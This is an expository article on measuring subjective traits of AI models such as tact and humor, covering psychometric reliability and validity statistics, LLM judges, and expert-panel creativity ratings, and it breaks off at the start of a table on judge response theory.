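# Measuring subjective traits of AI models: humor, tact and character

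## Subjective traits, reliability and validity

Subjective traits of an AI model are qualities such as humor, tact and character. People readily notice these traits in a chatbot's writing but disagree about them. Developers want to know whether a new version of a model is funnier or colder than the last one, and researchers want to compare models from different companies. A test of tact has no answer key, unlike a mathematics test, so evaluators collect judgments from people or other language models and turn them into scores. Most of their methods come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things like intelligence and personality, where researchers have faced the same difficulty for about a century.

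Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she missed a promotion and asks whether her presentation to the board was to blame. The chatbot answers that one presentation rarely decides a promotion, that her preparation sounds thorough, and that her manager could explain what mattered most. Ana finds the reply tactful because it spares the user's feelings and sends her to someone who knows. Ben finds it evasive because the user wanted an opinion on her presentation and did not get one. Ana rates the reply's tact 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and Ben rates it 3.

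The average of 4.5 matches neither opinion. Ana and Ben may mean different things by tact, or Ben may be a harsh marker who gives most replies a 3. Either of them might also choose a different number at another time. Even if a thousand readers agreed on 4.5 for this reply, the model might treat the next user quite differently, so the score for this reply would not be enough to score the model.

### Traits, constructs and ways of scoring

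A *trait* is a quality of a model's replies that holds across many prompts, so one tactful reply is only one piece of evidence for tact. The *construct* is the idea that an evaluator wants to capture, as distinct from the resulting score. Ana and Ben may well have scored different constructs under the same word, considerate phrasing for Ana and considerate honesty for Ben.

An *item* is one thing to be rated, such as a poem, a joke or a model's reply, and a *rater* is a person who scores items. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores or compares items in place of a person. The evaluator gives the judge a prompt containing the item and instructions, and the judge returns a number, a label or a choice between two items. A *rubric* is the written criteria that define each score, for both people and LLM judges. For example, a rubric for tact could require that a reply answer the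 user's question before it can earn a 6. Ana would then have to lower her score for the promotion reply, and she and Ben would agree more closely because the rubric's writer had chosen Ben's construct.

No statistic can determine what a trait such as tact should include. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists know, and they separate the debate about a concept from the debate about the instrument that measures it. People with different stakes in a chatbot can join the first debate without knowing anything about prompts or correlations.

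Raters can score items one at a time on a rating scale, as Ana and Ben did, or they can make a *paired comparison*, picking whichever of two items has more of the trait. LMArena, a public leaderboard, uses paired comparison. A user talks to two anonymous models at once and votes for the better one. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, likens this to a blind taste test and points out that the voters never have to define what "good" means. That makes the method usable for creative writing, where nobody can write down the correct answer. It also removes the problem of harsh raters, since a harsh rater and a mild one can prefer the same reply. However, a comparison doesn't show how much of the trait either item has, so one of two evasive replies can still win. A vote for "better" may also reflect tact, length or correctness, and the vote doesn't record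 which.

### Reliability, validity and the gap between them

*Reliability* is how far scores would stay the same if the study had used other, similar raters, prompts or occasions. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. An evaluator can estimate reliability from the ratings alone, but needs other evidence to assess validity. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity is separation from measures of other traits.

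Suppose an evaluator has tact and humor scores for 40 models, each from a human panel and from an LLM judge. The panel's and the judge's tact scores correlate at 0.6, which looks like decent convergence, but the judge's tact and humor scores correlate at 0.85. Both of the judge's scores then seem to reflect one general liking for a reply. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske developed a table for detecting this problem, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which holds the correlations among several traits and several methods of measuring them. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, sets out their criteria. Scores for one trait from two methods should correlate more strongly than scores for two traits from two methods, and also more strongly than scores for two traits from one method. The judge in the example fails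 the last criterion, because 0.85 is higher than 0.6. For language models, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built such a matrix from two questionnaires that the models filled in about themselves.

Discriminant evidence is easy to overstate. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adapted clinical personality-test scales that detect people hiding or exaggerating their faults, and applied them to language models' self-reports. Two scales for hiding faults correlated at 0.82, as they should, and one of them was almost unrelated to a scale for exaggerating faults (−0.10). That same scale correlated with accuracy at 0.36, which is also presented as evidence of separation because it was not statistically significant. But a correlation of 0.36 misses significance only in a sample of about thirty or fewer, so the two may still be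 related.

Low reliability also hides real convergence between measures. In classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error, the correlation between two scores can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a panel's tact scores have a reliability of 0.8 and a judge's have 0.5, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.63, even if both measure exactly the same construct.

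High reliability does not show that a judge is valid. An LLM judge that scored tact by counting apologies would give the same replies the same scores every time, and three such judges would agree perfectly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge like this to a thermometer welded to one reading, and they measured how close real judges come to it. Their construct was overclaiming, in which a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made small edits to claims, and three people who did not know which version was edited decided whether the edit had strengthened the claim. A valid judge should ignore the edits that changed only register, clause order or formatting, and respond to those that extended the claim to new cases or removed a hedge.

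Across seven LLM judges, verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of the harmless edits. They changed on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim and 21% of those that removed a hedge. A conventional robustness test would have used only the harmless edits, and these judges would have passed it. The 31.9% depends partly on the threshold Chen and colleagues used to turn the judges' graded scores into verdicts, which they chose so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed stable, and the figure for tact could be different. The same test can be used for tact with one change, which they point out. A shift of register doesn't affect overclaiming but does alter tone, so a test of tact would count it among the edits a judge must notice instead of the harmless ones.

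Adding more good judges may not fix a mismatch between the question they answer and the construct being measured. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating language models whose evaluators wanted to count false assertions. Their LLM judge flagged every statement that was incompatible with the facts, including those in which one model reported another's mistake. The same error appeared in the labels of three capable judges when the study scored them in the original way. The error was also correlated with the treatment being compared, so it biased the result in one direction, whereas random mistakes would only have added noise.

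Agreement with human votes is weaker evidence than it looks, because an LLM judge could match many of those votes without using the content of the answers. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on only the surface form of answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions.

### What goes into one rating

Psychometricians treat a single rating as a sum:

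rating = overall average + item quality + leniency + taste difference + noise

*Leniency* is a rater's tendency to score everything higher or lower than other raters do. A *taste difference*, or rater-by-item interaction, is a disagreement about which items are better that remains after adjusting for leniency. *Noise* is the variation in a rater's scores when they score the same item more than once. Ben's 3 for the promotion reply could come from low leniency, from a dislike of indirect answers that Ana does not share, or from noise, such as a bad mood that afternoon.

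*Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) uses a framework in which an item's quality is the average score it would get from all the raters who might have been asked. For a subjective trait, this means that quality is the consensus of a particular population of raters. Therapists and software engineers could each agree well among themselves about tact, yet the two groups could still give the same reply different average scores.

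If every rater scores every item only once, the data cannot separate a rater's taste from noise. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) therefore combines the two into one term. To find out whether a rater dislikes indirect answers or scored them low by chance, an evaluator has to have that rater score the same answers twice.

### Four coefficients from one table

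The following ratings show how the parts come apart. Three raters score four chatbot replies for tact.

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.00 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Mean | 4.50 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Rater 1 is lenient by 0.75 points, and Rater 2 is strict by the same amount. All three raters put C last. Raters 1 and 2 prefer B to D by one point, while Rater 3 prefers D to B by two points. This disagreement reflects either a difference in taste or noise.

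The arithmetic starts with three mean squares, each a measure of spread from one source.

- **Replies.** Square each reply's distance from the overall mean of 3.75, add the squares and multiply by the three raters. This gives 14.25. Divide by 3, one less than the number of replies, to get 4.75.
- **Raters.** Do the same with the rater means and multiply by the four replies. This gives 4.5. Divide by 2 to get 2.25.
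- **Residual.** The twelve scores have a total sum of squares of 22.25. Subtracting 14.25 and 4.5 leaves 3.5 for taste and noise together. Divide by 6 to get 0.583.

Each reply mean averages only three scores, so it still contains some taste and noise. Subtracting the residual mean square from the reply mean square and dividing by the number of raters gives an estimate of the variance due to real differences between replies, (4.75 − 0.583) / 3 = 1.389. For leniency, subtracting the residual from the rater mean square and dividing by the number of replies gives (2.25 − 0.583) / 4 = 0.417. The estimate for taste and noise together is the residual itself, 0.583.

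The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of variance in ratings due to real differences between items. It has several forms because what counts as error depends on how evaluators use the ratings.

| Coefficient | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Single rater, absolute agreement | 1.389 / (1.389 + 0.417 + 0.583) | 0.58 |
| Single rater, consistency | 1.389 / (1.389 + 0.583) | 0.70 |
| Panel of three, absolute agreement | 1.389 / (1.389 + (0.417 + 0.583) / 3) | 0.81 |
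| Panel of three, consistency (Cronbach's alpha) | 1.389 / (1.389 + 0.583 / 3) | 0.88 |

All four are correct. Absolute agreement counts differences in raters' leniency as error, while consistency ignores them. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) express this as two equations for a pair of raters' scores, x and y: agreement requires y = x, and consistency requires only that y = x plus a constant. A company that releases a model only if its replies average above 5 for tact needs absolute agreement, because a lenient panel would let a worse model through. A team that only wants to rank the four replies can ignore leniency if the same raters score all of them.

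*Single-rater reliability* describes the scores of one typical rater, and *panel reliability* describes the average of several. Averaging three scores cuts the error variance to a third, so the panel's figures are higher. Koo and Li base the choice between the two figures on how scoring will be done later. If one rater will do it, the single-rater figure applies, even when three people took part in the reliability study. Cronbach's alpha is the panel figure for consistency. Psychologists know it mainly from questionnaires, where the questions take the place of the raters.

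The same data could thus yield a reported reliability of 0.88 or 0.58. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers could search for the most flattering coefficient. Reporting single-rater and panel figures together prevents one form of this selective reporting. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* reports both for 132 chatbot answers to dental patients, each scored by three evaluators.

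Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both figures, here 0.58 and 0.70, and reading a clear gap between them as a sign of systematic differences between raters. They suggest confirming those differences with an F-test, which here divides the rater mean square by the residual mean square, giving 2.25 / 0.583 = 3.86. This is below 5.14, the usual 5% threshold for a table of this size, so four replies are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for Rater 1's apparent leniency.

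Alpha and the other consistency figures also require the same raters to score every item, a condition many chatbot evaluations don't meet. On a crowdsourcing site, three lenient raters may score one reply and three strict raters another. Differences in leniency then distort the ranking of the replies as well as the level of their scores. Ten Hove and colleagues account for this by adding part of the leniency variance back to the error term, in proportion to how little the raters overlap. With no overlap, consistency and absolute agreement are equal.

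Ten Hove and colleagues disagree with Koo and Li about whether an evaluator may treat a set of raters as fixed. Koo and Li allow this when the selected raters are the only ones of interest, and the result then applies to no other raters. Ten Hove and colleagues think this is almost never the case, since even supreme court judges are eventually replaced. The same concern applies to a team that always uses the same three LLM judges, because model providers retire old versions and the team will eventually need to know whether a replacement judge would change its scores.

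### Why reliability depends on the items

Removing reply C from the table lowers alpha from 0.88 to 0.17, even though no rater has changed a score. Reply C was clearly worse than the rest, and most of the agreement came from raters noticing that. Reliability is a ratio whose numerator is the spread of the items. A judge who can tell a rude reply from a kind one may be useless for choosing between two kind ones.

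Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates the effect with an LLM judge whose true error rate he knew. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, checked short science answers against ten-point checklists, and Zhu had built the answers so that the correct verdict on every point was certain. He then calculated KR-20, which is Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores, treating the checklist points as raters. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied.

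In Zhu's case, there is only one judge with one prompt. Without variation between judges, no calculation on the verdicts can show how much the judge influenced them. Zhu's two remedies are to use items with known correct answers or to use several versions of the judge or its instructions. Only the second is possible for tact, because it has no known correct answers.

Pooling different kinds of items inflates reliability in much the same way. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve people and six LLM judges scored 150 items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the panel of LLM judges reached an ICC of 0.94 over all items, but only 0.57 on the 25 news summaries. Li and colleagues call the pooled figure a "reliability illusion" and trace it to the benchmarks whose questions have clear-cut answers, such as whether two sentences mean the same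 thing.

### How many raters a panel needs

The Spearman-Brown formula converts single-rater reliability into panel reliability. If r is the reliability of one rater and R that of the average of k raters, then

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and, in the other direction,

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

For three raters and the single-rater consistency of 0.70 from the table, the forward formula gives an alpha of 0.88. *Before You Interpret the Profile* applies the same formula to two halves of a test instead of two raters. The halves correlate at 0.914, so the estimated reliability of the whole test is 0.955.

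Solving for k gives the number of raters for a target:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

Suppose one rater's tact scores have a reliability of 0.3, and an evaluator wants the panel's average to reach 0.8. The Spearman-Brown formula gives (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.2), or about 9.3, so the panel needs 10 raters. A target of 0.9 would take 21. The average can therefore be reliable even when individual raters agree only weakly, as long as the budget allows for enough of them.

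The backward formula helps compare published reliabilities from panels of different sizes. On MT-Bench, Li and colleagues report a reliability of 0.90 for a panel of twelve people and 0.63 for a panel of six LLM judges. They take the difference as a sign that LLM judges agree poorly on open-ended questions, but part of it comes from panel size. The formula gives a reliability of about 0.43 for one person and about 0.22 for one LLM judge. Twelve LLM judges of the same kind would reach roughly 0.77, which reduces the gap from 0.27 to about 0.13. People still agree better than LLM judges in this sample of 25 items.

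The formula assumes that new raters resemble the old ones and make independent errors, but language models trained on similar text may well share their errors. If ten LLM judges all rewarded apologies, the panel's reliability would be very high, but averaging their scores would not reduce the bonus for apologizing.

### Agreement on categories

In some evaluations, raters label each response as tactful or not. The percentage of items on which two raters agree is a natural measure of reliability, but raters would agree on some items even if they guessed. *Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, corrects for this chance agreement.

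Let Ana and Ben label 100 replies. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 35. On 15 replies only Ana says yes, and on 10 only Ben does. They agree on 75%. Ana says yes to 55 replies in all and Ben to 50, so if they had handed out these labels at random they would both have said yes to 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% and both no to 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%. Chance agreement is 50%, and

kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

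A kappa of 0.5 means that the raters' agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is very high, if nearly all items get the same label.

Cohen's kappa requires two raters who have both labeled every item, and its basic form treats all disagreements as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha, a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha, has neither limit. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, small samples, and scales from unordered categories to measured quantities.

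Krippendorff's alpha depends heavily on the type of scale assumed. In the table of four replies, no two raters gave the same score to any reply, so alpha is −0.16, worse than chance, when the scores are treated as unordered labels. It rises to 0.51 when the calculation treats a difference between 4 and 5 as small and one between 1 and 6 as large. This is close to the absolute-agreement ICC of 0.58 for one rater, since differences in leniency between raters lower both.

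### Cut-offs

Researchers describe ICC values in words. Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel-fracture scans, uses the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's cut-offs, under which 0.60 is good and 0.75 is excellent. The table's panel ICC of 0.81 is good under Koo and Li's scheme and excellent under Cicchetti's. The label also depends on whether the ICC is for a single rater or for the panel's average. *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, in which four reviewers scored medical guidelines, describes agreement as "substantial" for one reviewer (0.73) and "almost perfect" for the average of four (0.91).

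These labels are conventions, and Koo and Li themselves state that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. A panel reliability of 0.6 may be high enough to detect a model that is much ruder than its predecessor but far too low to rank five polite ones. Koo and Li advise evaluators to use at least 30 varied items and at least three raters, and to apply any label to the whole confidence interval. For the four replies, the 95% interval around the single-rater consistency of 0.70 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98, which covers every label from poor to excellent.

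## Poems and stories rated for creativity by expert panels

Creativity researchers were scoring poems without an answer key decades before anyone scored chatbot replies. Many of them use the *Consensual Assessment Technique*, published by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in 1982. People who know a field separately rate a set of poems, stories or collages without a rubric, and each item's creativity score is the average of its ratings. In *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, Baer and McKool (2014) compare such a panel to a Nobel Prize committee, which also has no checklist. Because the raters decide for themselves what creativity means, the scores depend heavily on who the raters are, and several studies have compared different kinds of rater on the same items.

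### Amabile's definition and procedure

Amabile wanted to know how circumstances, such as the promise of a reward, affect people's creativity. The tests of the time, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, were poorly suited to this because their designers wanted to bring out lasting differences between individuals. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, also object that the scoring often followed the test author's own intuition about what is creative.

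Amabile defined creativity in two ways. In her theory, a creative product is a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. For measurement, a product is "creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", and appropriate observers are people familiar with the domain. The raters see neither definition. The procedure Hennessey and colleagues describe is roughly as follows.

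1. **A common task.** Everyone makes the same kind of thing from the same instructions. In the collage task, participants get cardboard, glue and colored paper, and have about 15 minutes to make a design that makes them feel silly. The task should need little special skill, or else skill will swamp the effect of the circumstances.
2. **Raters who know the domain.** They need roughly equal experience of it, but they don't have to be creative themselves.
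3. **Independent work.** The raters do not confer, and the researcher neither trains them nor gives them criteria.
4. **Relative ratings.** Raters compare the items with one another. If they compared a student's haiku with the best poems ever written, nearly every haiku would get the lowest score.
5. **Random order.** Each rater sees the items in a different order. With a single order, raters might agree only because they all got tired at the same point.
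6. **Separate ratings of other qualities.** When the task is new, raters also score technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check whether "creative" just meant "well made" or "I like it".
7. **A reliability check.** If panel reliability reaches about 0.70, usually as Cronbach's alpha, the researcher averages the ratings.

Researchers deliberately give the raters no rubric. Raters who have learned a researcher's criteria will agree more, but partly because of the training, just as a rubric that required a direct answer would bring Ana closer to Ben's idea of tact. Amabile also doubted that anyone could list the features that make a product creative. Baer told the raters in one of his studies, "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery". But because raters never have to explain a score, nobody knows afterwards what they were responding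 to.

Relative rating also has a drawback. Raters in several of these studies first sorted the items into low, medium and high, and then spread them over six levels. When the instructions also ask for roughly equal numbers at each level, every rater's average should be near 3.5. This removes most differences in leniency, but also any information about whether the whole set is good. Baer and McKool point out that the same poem could score high among pedestrian poems and low among better ones. They suggest including a few works that already have trusted ratings. Similarly, if one panel rated a chatbot's poems in March and another rated its successor's in June, the two averages would not be comparable unless the sets shared some poems.

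### Thirteen experts and the work of eighth-graders

Early studies compared only products made from identical instructions. In *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile tested whether experts would still agree when the assignments differed. From a national collection of classroom writing, they took 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders. Thirteen experts rated all of them by mail on a six-point scale. Five were writers or editors, four taught creative writing and four were psychologists who studied creativity.

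Panel reliability was 0.957 for the narratives, 0.940 for the stories and 0.868 for the poems. Baer and colleagues attribute these unusually high figures to the wide range of ability in a national sample, the same effect that reply C had on alpha.

The three figures also depend on the size of the panel. They correspond to single-rater reliabilities of 0.63, 0.55 and 0.34 under the Spearman-Brown formula. One expert's ratings of the poems therefore predict another's poorly, although the average of thirteen experts' ratings is reliable.

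Baer and colleagues also measured agreement between individual raters directly and got higher numbers. They drew three random pairs of raters for each kind of writing, and the average correlations were 0.79 for narratives, 0.76 for stories and 0.66 for poems. These correlations do not fit the panel figures. If typical pairs correlated at 0.66 on the poems, thirteen raters would have a panel reliability of about 0.96, well above the reported 0.868. The three pairs, out of a possible 78, may have agreed unusually well. The converted values are the safer estimate because they draw on all thirteen raters.

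### Poets, fiction writers and students

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so some researchers have used undergraduates instead. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested this substitution on 205 poems. College students had about ten minutes to write a "SciFaiku", a science-fiction haiku of three lines and fewer than 17 syllables. Ten published poets and 106 other students, who took part for course credit, rated the poems.

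Kaufman, Baer and Cole did the same in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009) with 203 very short stories, which students wrote in ten minutes under the title "2305" or "Execution". The experts were ten published writers, most with graduate degrees in creative writing or English. The table shows the panel reliabilities from the two studies, the reliability of ten raters of each kind, and the reliability of one rater, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

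| Items and raters | Full panel | Ten raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, 10 poets | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Poems, 106 students | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Stories, 10 writers | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Stories, 106 students | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The students' figure for poetry in the first column is higher than the poets' because it averages the ratings of 106 students. One student's ratings predict another's only weakly. It took all 106 students to match ten writers on the stories, while about 37 would have matched ten poets on the poems, partly because the poets agreed with each other less than the fiction writers did.

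A large panel can therefore pass the usual threshold of 0.70 much more easily. Ten raters reach it when their single-rater reliability is 0.19, while 106 raters need only 0.02.

Averaging can make the students' scores stable without making them match the poets' scores. The two panels' averages correlated at only 0.22 on the poems, against 0.71 on the stories. Measurement error explains little of the gap. With reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.94, the poets' and students' averages could have correlated as highly as 0.88, and correcting for unreliability raises the 0.22 to about 0.24. For the stories, the same correction gives 0.77. The students shared a standard for poems, since their average was very reliable, but it had little to do with the poets' standard.

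Neither study shows what standard the students used, because no rater had to explain their ratings. In the story study, Kaufman and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the contrast, because many people read fiction and few read poetry. That is plausible, but two kinds of writing are too few to test it.

The students also gave the poems higher scores, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09, and Kaufman and colleagues think the poets had higher standards. This comparison is doubtful because the scale ended at 6, yet the paper lists the students' average for one poem as 6.88. Either the students used a different scale or the data contain an error. A longer scale would not affect the correlation between the panels, but the averages would not be comparable.

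Whether the students were wrong depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. Kaufman and colleagues compare the Academy Awards, where film professionals vote, with the People's Choice Awards, where the public does. A studio that wants to forecast ticket sales may learn more from the public's votes. Someone evaluating a chatbot's jokes would likewise have to decide beforehand whether "funny" means funny to comedians or to ordinary users.

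### Raters between novice and expert

In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) propose quasi-experts as a compromise between experts and novices. Quasi-experts, such as graduate students in art, know a field better than novices but have no standing in it. Kaufman and Baer review a study in which high-school students with a gift for writing rated 28 poems and 27 stories. The students' average ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories. The correlation for poems is far above the 0.22 for ordinary college students, but the comparison is rough because the college students rated different poems by different authors.

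Experts of different kinds do not fully agree either. When creative writers and psychologists rated the same works, their ratings correlated at 0.87 for poems but 0.67 for stories. Amabile's first study, with 22 children's collages, found a correlation of 0.65 between artists and art teachers but only 0.44 between artists and psychologists.

Raters with more expertise are not always better. In a study of children's musical compositions that Kaufman and Baer describe, three composers disagreed so much that the researcher could not use their ratings, while music teachers agreed with one another. Hennessey and colleagues report that college students and their peers saw significant differences in creativity among the students' own three-dimensional artworks, but three professional artists did not. A rater used to much better work may find it hard to tell beginners' work apart. Kaufman and Baer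 therefore want raters who know both the field and the level of the work. They would rather have fourth-graders' poems judged by someone with experience of children than by a Pulitzer juror.

Another option is to calibrate novices. Dollinger and Shafran (2005) showed five people with psychology backgrounds a set of drawings with experts' ratings. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their average ratings correlated at about 0.9 with those of five artists. This training breaks the rules of the technique, but the novices learn the experts' standard instead of the researcher's. The evidence is thin. The study had no untrained group, so the five might have done nearly as well without the training. Researchers would also still need to collect expert ratings for each new kind of item.

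### Telling designers to ignore technique

*A CAT with caveats* (Jeffries, 2015) examined graphic design, a field where experts had not agreed. In its pilot studies, panel reliability was 0.56 for T-shirt designs and 0.69 for designs that express a word through its lettering. Jeffries suspected that some designers marked down rough sketches while others ignored the execution and judged the idea.

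In the main study, 16 professional designers rated 60 student works, 30 made from lettering and 30 that paired two images. For each task, eight designers received ordinary instructions. The other eight were told to judge only creativity and set aside overlapping qualities such as technical execution and aesthetic appeal.

| Task | Ordinary instructions | Told to discount technique |
|---|---|---|
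| Lettering, panel of eight | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Lettering, one rater | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Paired images, panel of eight | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Paired images, one rater | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Agreement rose in both tasks, but the study is too small to rule out chance. With eight raters and 30 items, the 95% interval around 0.73 is about 0.55 to 0.85, which includes 0.82. The instruction also didn't clearly change what the designers measured. On the lettering task, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.82, which is as high as expected given their reliabilities. On the image task, the correlation was 0.62, so a real difference is more plausible there.

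Jeffries gives more weight to the correlation between each student's two scores, one for each task. It was 0.43 under the special instruction and 0.11 under the ordinary one. He concludes that researchers can add the two scores into one measure of a student's creativity in graphic design only under the special instruction. But with 30 students, the confidence interval around 0.11 reaches about 0.45, so this difference is uncertain as well.

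A wider range of quality among the works could also, by itself, have raised reliability above that of the pilots. Jeffries thought the pilot works had been too similar, so for each task he used course grades to pick five works at each of six levels of quality. He also changed one of the tasks and used only working designers as raters, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

The instruction falls between a rubric and no rubric because it specifies only what creativity is not and leaves the rest to the rater. An evaluator could likewise ask people to rate a reply's tact while disregarding its length and factual accuracy, without defining tact.

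### Does agreement show validity?

Hennessey and colleagues make the strongest claim for the technique, writing that by definition "interjudge reliability in this method is equivalent to construct validity". On their view, if appropriate judges independently agree that a poem is creative, their agreement settles the question.

The poetry study shows how much the technique depends on choosing "the right people" as judges. The 106 students' average ratings were even more reliable than the poets', but they ranked the poems differently. Agreement therefore can't be enough to make a ranking a valid measure of creativity, and preferring the poets' ranking requires some other reason. Kaufman and colleagues, who support the technique, accept that a high alpha shows only that the experts tended to agree, and that experts may still apply inappropriate standards, misunderstand the instructions or have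 a biased agenda. In their view, expertise gives the ratings face validity, meaning that it makes sense to trust such people, but any stronger claim of validity needs further evidence.

One of Hennessey's experiments, published in 1994, shows that raters can agree with each other and still be influenced by information other than the work itself. Three groups of undergraduates rated the same collages, made by children and adults. One group was told the artists' true ages, another was given the ages reversed, and a third was told nothing. Agreement was high in all three groups, but the raters who were given ages, true or false, gave higher creativity scores than those who weren't.

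Judges may also agree because they share training or follow the same fashions. Ten poets who came through similar workshops may prize the same mannerisms, even if they rate the poems independently. Hennessey and colleagues themselves hold that every judgment of creativity is bound to its time and place. They cite a study in which teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea agreed well with others in their own country about the work of local children. Each group rated different children, so the study shows consensus within four cultures but not whether the four would agree with one another.

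Kaufman and Baer reply that a panel of experts can only be overruled by other experts. Experts may fail to recognize a work that breaks the rules of their field, and it can take a new generation to see its worth. Kaufman and Baer argue that this hardly matters for the everyday work in most studies, since a student's ten-minute haiku is unlikely to change the rules of poetry. Their reply addresses the worry about neglected genius better than the worry about mannerisms, because a fashionable phrase could raise the score of an ordinary haiku too.

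Defenders also have evidence beyond agreement among raters. In one of Amabile's collage studies, which Baer and McKool summarize, creativity ratings correlated at 0.81 with novel use of materials, but at only 0.13 with technical goodness and −0.26 with neatness, so the raters were evidently not just rewarding careful work. This result does not hold for every task. Jeffries notes correlations as high as 0.77 between creativity and technical goodness elsewhere in Amabile's early studies. In the collage study, creativity also correlated at 0.76 with complexity. Baer and McKool consider complexity part of creativity, but the raters may have been impressed by visible effort.

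Experiments provide stronger evidence that the scores reflect something real in the work. Baer and McKool describe one in which people who practiced poetry-related skills then wrote more creative poems than an untrained group, but not more creative stories. In other studies, people who expected a reward or an evaluation generally produced less creative work. If the raters didn't know who was in which group, ratings that reflected only their own habits would not differ between groups in these ways. The experiments can't establish, however, that creativity is the best name for what the scores measure.

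Baer and colleagues stress that their ratings assess the work, not the people who made it, and that those people might have done better or worse on another assignment. According to Baer and McKool, people's scores in different fields, such as poetry and collage, tend to have correlations near zero, especially after researchers control for general intelligence. If language models are like people in this respect, a high score for a model's haiku would be little evidence that its short stories are creative.

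### One name for many procedures

Cseh and Jeffries argue in *A Scattered CAT* (2019) that researchers apply the consensual assessment technique so differently that its results are hard to compare. They found panels as small as two raters, one study with 134, and scales of three to ten points. In one data set each rater appears to have scored 3,564 responses, so it is doubtful that anyone compared each response with all the others. Some studies trained their raters. Others did not report whether raters had been told to compare the items with each other or with the field as a whole, although the procedure depends on that instruction.

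Cseh and Jeffries want experiments on how each choice affects the scores, and fuller reporting in the meantime, but they do not propose a fixed protocol. They also warn that panels of more than ten raters could produce a false positive for reliability. However, a larger panel's average really is more reliable, and the mistake is to read its alpha as agreement between individual raters.

Some of the variation is harmless within a study. If all raters use a ten-point scale, they can still rank the poems. But comparing an alpha of 0.83 from one study with 0.92 from another is a problem, since the raters, items and instructions may all differ. Defenders of the technique reply that it has held up well when researchers changed it, as with the eighth-graders' mixed assignments. Kaufman and Baer add that researchers should describe their raters' expertise or cite evidence that such raters match experts.

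### Judge response theory

A plain average weights every rater equally, and the Spearman-Brown formula treats raters as interchangeable. In 2019, Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme dropped this assumption with *judge response theory* (creativity researchers call raters "judges"). It adapts item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of candidates together. Judge response theory treats each poem as a candidate and each rater as an exam question.

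Each rater has a severity, b, and a power to discriminate, a. Each poem has a creativity level, θ, on a scale where 0 is average and most poems fall between −2 and 2. The probability that a rater gives a poem at least a 4 is then

P(4 or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

A poem whose creativity equals the rater's severity, b, has an even chance of getting a 4 or higher. The larger a is, the faster the chance rises around that point. One version of the model covers the full six-point scale by giving each rater a separate b for every step, from "at least 2" to "at least 6". Three invented raters illustrate the effects of a and b.

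| Rater | Severity (b) | Discrimination (a) | Weak poem (θ = −1) | Strong poem (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
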